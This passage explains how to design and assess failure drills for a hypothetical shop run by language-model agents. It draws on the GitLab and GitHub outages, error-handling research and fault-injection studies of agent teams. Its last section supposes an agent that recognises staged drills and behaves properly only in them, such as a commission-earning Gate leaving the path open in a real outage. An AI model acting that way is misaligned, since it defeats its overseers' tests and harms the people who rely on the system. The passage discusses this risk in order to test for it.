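GitLab had a primary database and a standby, like the shop. On 31 January 2017, heavy load made the standby fall so far behind that engineers had to empty it and copy the primary onto it again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the copying program then waited without showing any progress, which was normal but not mentioned in the company's written instructions. An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the standby's directory, but started emptying the primary's by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

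GitLab had four procedures that might have recovered the data.

| Procedure | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to cloud storage | The storage was empty, because the export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error every time |
| Daily snapshots of server disks | GitLab had never switched them on for the database servers |
| The standby | The engineers had already emptied it |
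| Daily copy for the test environment | It worked, but it was almost 24 hours old |

The export program had emailed its error reports, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. By luck, an engineer had copied the database to the test environment about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated experiment. GitLab restored the database from that copy, which took around 18 hours because the test environment had slow disks. The company lost about six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

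GitLab had left the disk snapshots off because it wrongly assumed that at least one of the other procedures would work. The company also found that nobody had tested the export regularly because nobody was responsible for testing it.

### GitHub's automatic takeover

GitHub's plan did run, as its designers had configured it. A program called Orchestrator monitored the databases and could make another server the primary. Copies of Orchestrator at several sites decided by majority when to do this, using Raft, a consensus protocol like Paxos.

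On 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut off GitHub's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. The company's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how the copies of Orchestrator at two other sites formed a majority and moved the database primaries to the West Coast. The East Coast servers still held a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast servers, which began to accept new ones. Neither side then had a complete record, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

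The false assumption was that GitHub's applications could use a primary wherever Orchestrator put it. Many of them ran on the East Coast and couldn't work properly when most of their database calls had to cross the country. GitHub chose to protect the data rather than restore normal service quickly, and the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub lost no user data, but engineers had to reconcile the leftover writes afterwards, including 954 on one of the busiest groups of servers.

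GitHub tested its procedure for restoring backups at least once a day, so it knew roughly how long a restoration would take. But it had never needed to rebuild a whole group of servers this way. The rebuilt copies took longer to catch up than the engineers had predicted, partly because traffic rose as people in Europe woke up. The outage also lasted so long that about 200,000 notifications passed an internal expiry time, and GitHub dropped them when it began to process its backlog.

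The shop's rule that Standby waits for Gate would probably have prevented the conflicting records, but it would have closed the shop for 43 seconds. It wouldn't have helped with the slow applications. To deal with those, the developer would have to find out whether the shop's web servers can work with Standby's database under a normal load.

### Code that runs only when something goes wrong

Two well-known accidents can't show how common such failures are. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data on many machines. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

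In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected a survivable error but handled it wrongly. Error-handling code is like a small contingency plan, since it runs only if a particular thing goes wrong. The table shows what was wrong with the error-handling code.

| Fault | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
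| The programmer had left a note such as "TODO" instead of finishing the code | 2% |
| The code contained a mistake that would have shown up the first time it ran | 23% |
| The code failed in a complex situation that the programmers hadn't foreseen | 34% |
| The failure had another cause | 8% |

The first four rows total 58%, the share that Yuan and colleagues think simple tests or careful code reviews would have caught. One unfinished "TODO" took down a system of 4,000 machines.

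Testing each line once wouldn't have caught the complex cases. In one of them, a machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was damaged. The coordinating machine accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as unrecoverable. A faulty Watcher could do similar harm in the shop, because the plan requires Gate to act on Watcher's declarations.

The study examined only failures and didn't count the many errors that software handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't measure how often error handling fails. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 21 came from one system, HBase. The sample came from lists of software bugs, which tend to leave out configuration mistakes like GitLab's.

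Of the 198 failures in the full sample, 77% needed more than one event to set them off, but 90% needed no more than three. Where a failure needed more than one event, the order mattered in 88% of cases. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, so a developer can find many such faults on a small copy of the system.

### Five causes

The failures above suggest five ways in which a contingency plan can go wrong. One accident can involve several of them.

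| Cause | Recorded example | Possible example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is out of date | GitLab's export program was older than its database | Gate's script closes a path that the web servers no longer use |
| A resource is gone | GitLab's standby was already empty | Gate's password has expired |
| A role is empty | Nobody was responsible for testing GitLab's export | Watcher calls an engineer who has left the company |
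| The trigger is ambiguous | A 43-second break led to the same response as the loss of a data centre | A slow network looks like a dead database |
| The response makes matters worse | GitHub's takeover caused a day of disruption | Standby's database is too slow for normal traffic |

A developer can check for the first three without staging an outage. A program can log in with Gate's password every day, restore Standby's copy on a spare machine and ask the engineer to answer a test call. Standby's duty to keep its copy current applies before any trigger, but it is useful only if someone makes such checks. The checks must test a job's result as well as whether it started. GitLab's export job started every day and produced nothing. The checks also need an alarm that someone will notice has stopped working. For example, the program could report every success, so that a missing report is a warning.

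The other two causes depend on how the agents and the database behave together during an event, so looking for them takes a drill.

### Breaking teams on purpose

Language-model agents can also fail because they send each other ordinary sentences, so a message may lose half of its content and still look complete. Researchers study such problems with *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and compare the result with a run without one.

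In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the messages of agent teams working on 100 tasks, such as managing an online shop and repairing software. They dropped, delayed, cut short or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed.

That figure depends heavily on the team's layout. Two of the layouts, a chain of agents and a supervisor with one worker, had only one path for the worker's results, and they succeeded in about 3% of runs with a fault. In the third layout, the worker also sent its results directly to the agent that made the final decision, and 53.0% of runs succeeded. The faults in the main experiment didn't touch this direct path, so the experiment's design accounts for much of the advantage. When the original request to the worker was lost, there were no results to send on the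 direct path, and the three layouts did about equally well. In the shop, a second route for Gate's confirmation would help only if it didn't share a cable with the first.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. That share was 76.2% among failures where a message had lost part of its content. When the worker's results never arrived, every failure gave a warning. By analogy, Standby is more likely to notice that Gate's confirmation is missing than that it lacks the test result showing the path is closed. A fixed program should therefore check that the confirmation contains every required field.

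Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed delivery faults, while checking the content of messages and fetching fresh evidence fixed incomplete or altered messages. Neither helped much with the other kind of fault. With a single path, the two together rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was faulty, but none of 18 when the same fault also affected the replacement.

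In one of these tests, the teams with a direct path completed every task without any protection, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted wrong evidence along the way. A drill that measured only the final result would not have detected these errors.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also tampered with the agents' instructions. They tested 15 types of fault on three existing systems, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the models. The table covers two of the systems. MetaGPT passes a programming task down a line of agents, while Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has one agent check the others' work. The figures show how many tasks each team still completed with the fault, out of those it could normally complete.

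| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| An agent must trust another without checking | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| An agent has a confused or overlapping role | 24% to 32% | 79% with GPT-5, 91% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| The task is contradictory or vague | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Messages repeat, loop or go to the wrong agent | Over 93% | Not tested |

The last row doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on message faults, because the two experiments introduced different faults. Jia and colleagues sent messages too often or to the wrong place, and MetaGPT has fixed rules that filter out many such messages. Zhou and colleagues removed or changed information that the team needed.

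The first row applies directly to the shop, where Gate must accept Watcher's declaration and ignore its own readings. The developer can limit the harm from a faulty Watcher by having a program reject any declaration that doesn't include 30 seconds of failed connection attempts.

Studies also disagree about which layout is the most robust. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) reported that a hierarchical layout lost the least performance when agents made mistakes, 5.5% against 10.5% and 23.7% for two other layouts. In that hierarchy, two agents below a leader could talk to each other, which may have let them correct errors. The supervisor in the later study had one worker and no other source for the worker's results. Developers therefore can't tell much about how a team will cope with a fault just from knowing that it is hierarchical. *Rethinking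 the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of language-model agents withstood faulty members better than teams of traditional agents did.

The agent teams in Zhou's and Jia's experiments were doing ordinary work when the faults occurred, and had no contingency plan. The experiments show which faults are worth staging in tests, but they don't measure how often a joint contingency plan works.

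### Six drills for the shop

A tester needs to know what the agents ought to do. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for testing language-model teams, identifies the lack of such a specification as a main difficulty, because descriptions of the agents are usually scattered across prompts, comments and settings. The shop's plan already lists who must do what for whom, so the developer can turn it into drills like these.

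| Drill | What the developer stages | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | The main database goes offline | Watcher alerts Gate and the engineer, Gate closes the path and confirms within ten seconds, and Standby takes over |
| Near miss | The database is silent for 28 seconds and then answers | Nobody declares a failure, and the path stays open |
| Missing agent | Gate crashes just before the database goes offline | Standby remains a copy, and Watcher calls the engineer again |
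| Old version | Gate starts the shift with last month's plan | The vote to adopt the plan fails, and the engineer learns why |
| Two triggers | The payment company reports missing orders as the database goes offline | Gate closes the path and saves the paid orders for later |
| Late cancellation | The engineer cancels after Standby has begun to take over | Standby finishes and tells the engineer that it was too late |

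The near miss is the only drill in which the agents should do nothing. Without it, a Watcher that declared a failure at every delay could pass every drill.

The developer can run each drill as follows:

1. Write down the expected result of every step before starting.
2. Run the same session with no fault. The testing program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has a setting for this, which passes every tool call through unchanged.
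3. Stage the event, and record what each agent actually received.
4. Compare every step with the expected result, including the steps in a drill that ended well.
5. Restore the starting state, and check that no old declaration or confirmation remains.

The third step matters because a staged fault doesn't always reach the agents. In Zhou's main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect. In a separate test of 3,600 network disturbances, 36.0% had no recorded effect on the messages. If the developer unplugs a cable and the agents do nothing wrong, the fault may not have reached them.

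*SSCBench* (2026) argues that a test can show that an agent ignored contrary evidence only if the evidence was visible to the agent before it first relied on the false information. Suppose Watcher declares a failure in the near-miss drill although the database has answered. If the answer reached Watcher a second after the declaration, Watcher did not ignore it, and the drill has revealed a slow connection.

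Yuan and colleagues' findings suggest that tests should combine events and vary their order. Six staged events make 30 ordered pairs and 120 ordered triples, which a program could run overnight on a copy of the shop. Some existing tools cover only part of this. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents and calls to models and tools, but faults in coordination were still future work. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) scores an agent's response to a staged fault in a group of servers, but each scenario has only one fault.

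### How much do 30 successful drills prove?

Suppose the plan fails in a fraction p of drills, and that the drills are independent. The chance that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a plan passes all 30 of its drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. A plan that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 drills about 4% of the time.

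| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The approximation 3/n is slightly too high when n is small, so the table gives 26% for ten drills instead of 30%. If one of the 30 drills fails, the bound rises to about 15%. If the developer repairs the fault, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the plan.

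The bound also applies only to the kind of drill the developer ran. If the 30 drills are five runs of each of the six types, the bound for any one type is 45%.

Some types need more runs than others. With one real failure every two years, a plan that fails 10% of the time would go wrong about once in 20 years. But if harmless delays are 100 times as common as failures, the shop has 50 a year, and a 10% rate of false alarms would cause five unnecessary switches a year. Bringing the bound down to one unnecessary switch every two years takes about 300 near-miss drills without a false alarm. Near misses are easy to stage because the developer can replay old logs to Watcher without touching the database.

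Making the runs independent is harder. Thirty runs on one quiet afternoon share the same network, load and valid password, so they may all succeed because of conditions that won't hold in December. Spreading them over several weeks and different loads helps, but the drills still cover only events the developer thought of.

### Can drills do harm?

A drill can cause an outage. Some companies accept this risk and practise *chaos engineering*, which *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes as injecting faults into a system that real customers are using and observing the effects. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system can start new ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses the same approach to test language-model agents.

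A live drill doesn't require anyone to build a realistic copy. GitLab's test environment had much slower disks than the real site and lacked some of its data, so a drill there could have given a misleading recovery time. But live drills can be expensive. If each one closes the shop for 20 seconds and a second costs $20, 30 live drills cost $12,000, more than the $8,000 a year that the plan is supposed to save, while four a year cost $1,600. The developer can therefore run most drills on a copy and a few on the real shop, at a quiet hour, with the engineer present and a fresh backup already made.

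A planned takeover of this kind would probably have shown GitHub that its applications couldn't use a distant database. Engineers could have stopped writes first to keep the records consistent. After the outage, GitHub decided to block takeovers between regions and to start testing failure scenarios systematically.

### Results that go out of date

A successful drill is evidence only about the model, instructions and tools the agents had that day. Conventional software has the same problem, as GitLab's outdated export program shows. With language models, though, an apparent improvement can make a team less reliable. In Jia's experiment, Table-Critic kept 71% of its normal successes under blind trust with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better when nothing was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the stronger model following the harmful instruction more strictly.

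Some drill results should last longer than others. In Zhou's experiments, switching models rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the layout with a direct path rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. If a drill succeeds because a fixed script prevents Standby from taking over without a confirmation, a new model is unlikely to change that. The developer should repeat a drill after every update if its success depended on Watcher judging an unclear log correctly. It also helps to fix the model version where the provider allows this, and to run all the drills before moving to a new one.

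### Agents that recognise a drill

An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that an outage is staged, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A database called "test-db", an order history with three customers or a failure at exactly ten o'clock every Monday could reveal that an outage is a drill. An agent with a reason to break the plan, such as the Gate that earns commission on every order, could then close the path in drills and leave it open in a real outage, just as a program that recognises a simulation can defeat Oesterheld's method. Even 300 successful drills would not show what such an agent would do in a real outage.

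Frequent drills could cause the opposite mistake, in which Gate takes a real declaration for a drill and doesn't treat it as urgent. The plan should therefore tell the agents to respond the same way whether or not they suspect a drill, since only the engineer needs to know which it is.

The developer can make drills harder to recognise by using the normal channels, realistic data and irregular times. It can also compare how Watcher responds to staged and real harmless delays, since real ones happen about 50 times a year in this example. If Watcher raises false alarms in 2% of the staged delays but 20% of the real ones, the drills aren't a fair test of Watcher. Real failures are too rare to compare takeovers in the same way, so the steps that could corrupt the records should rely on fixed scripts, which run the same code in a drill as in a real outage.
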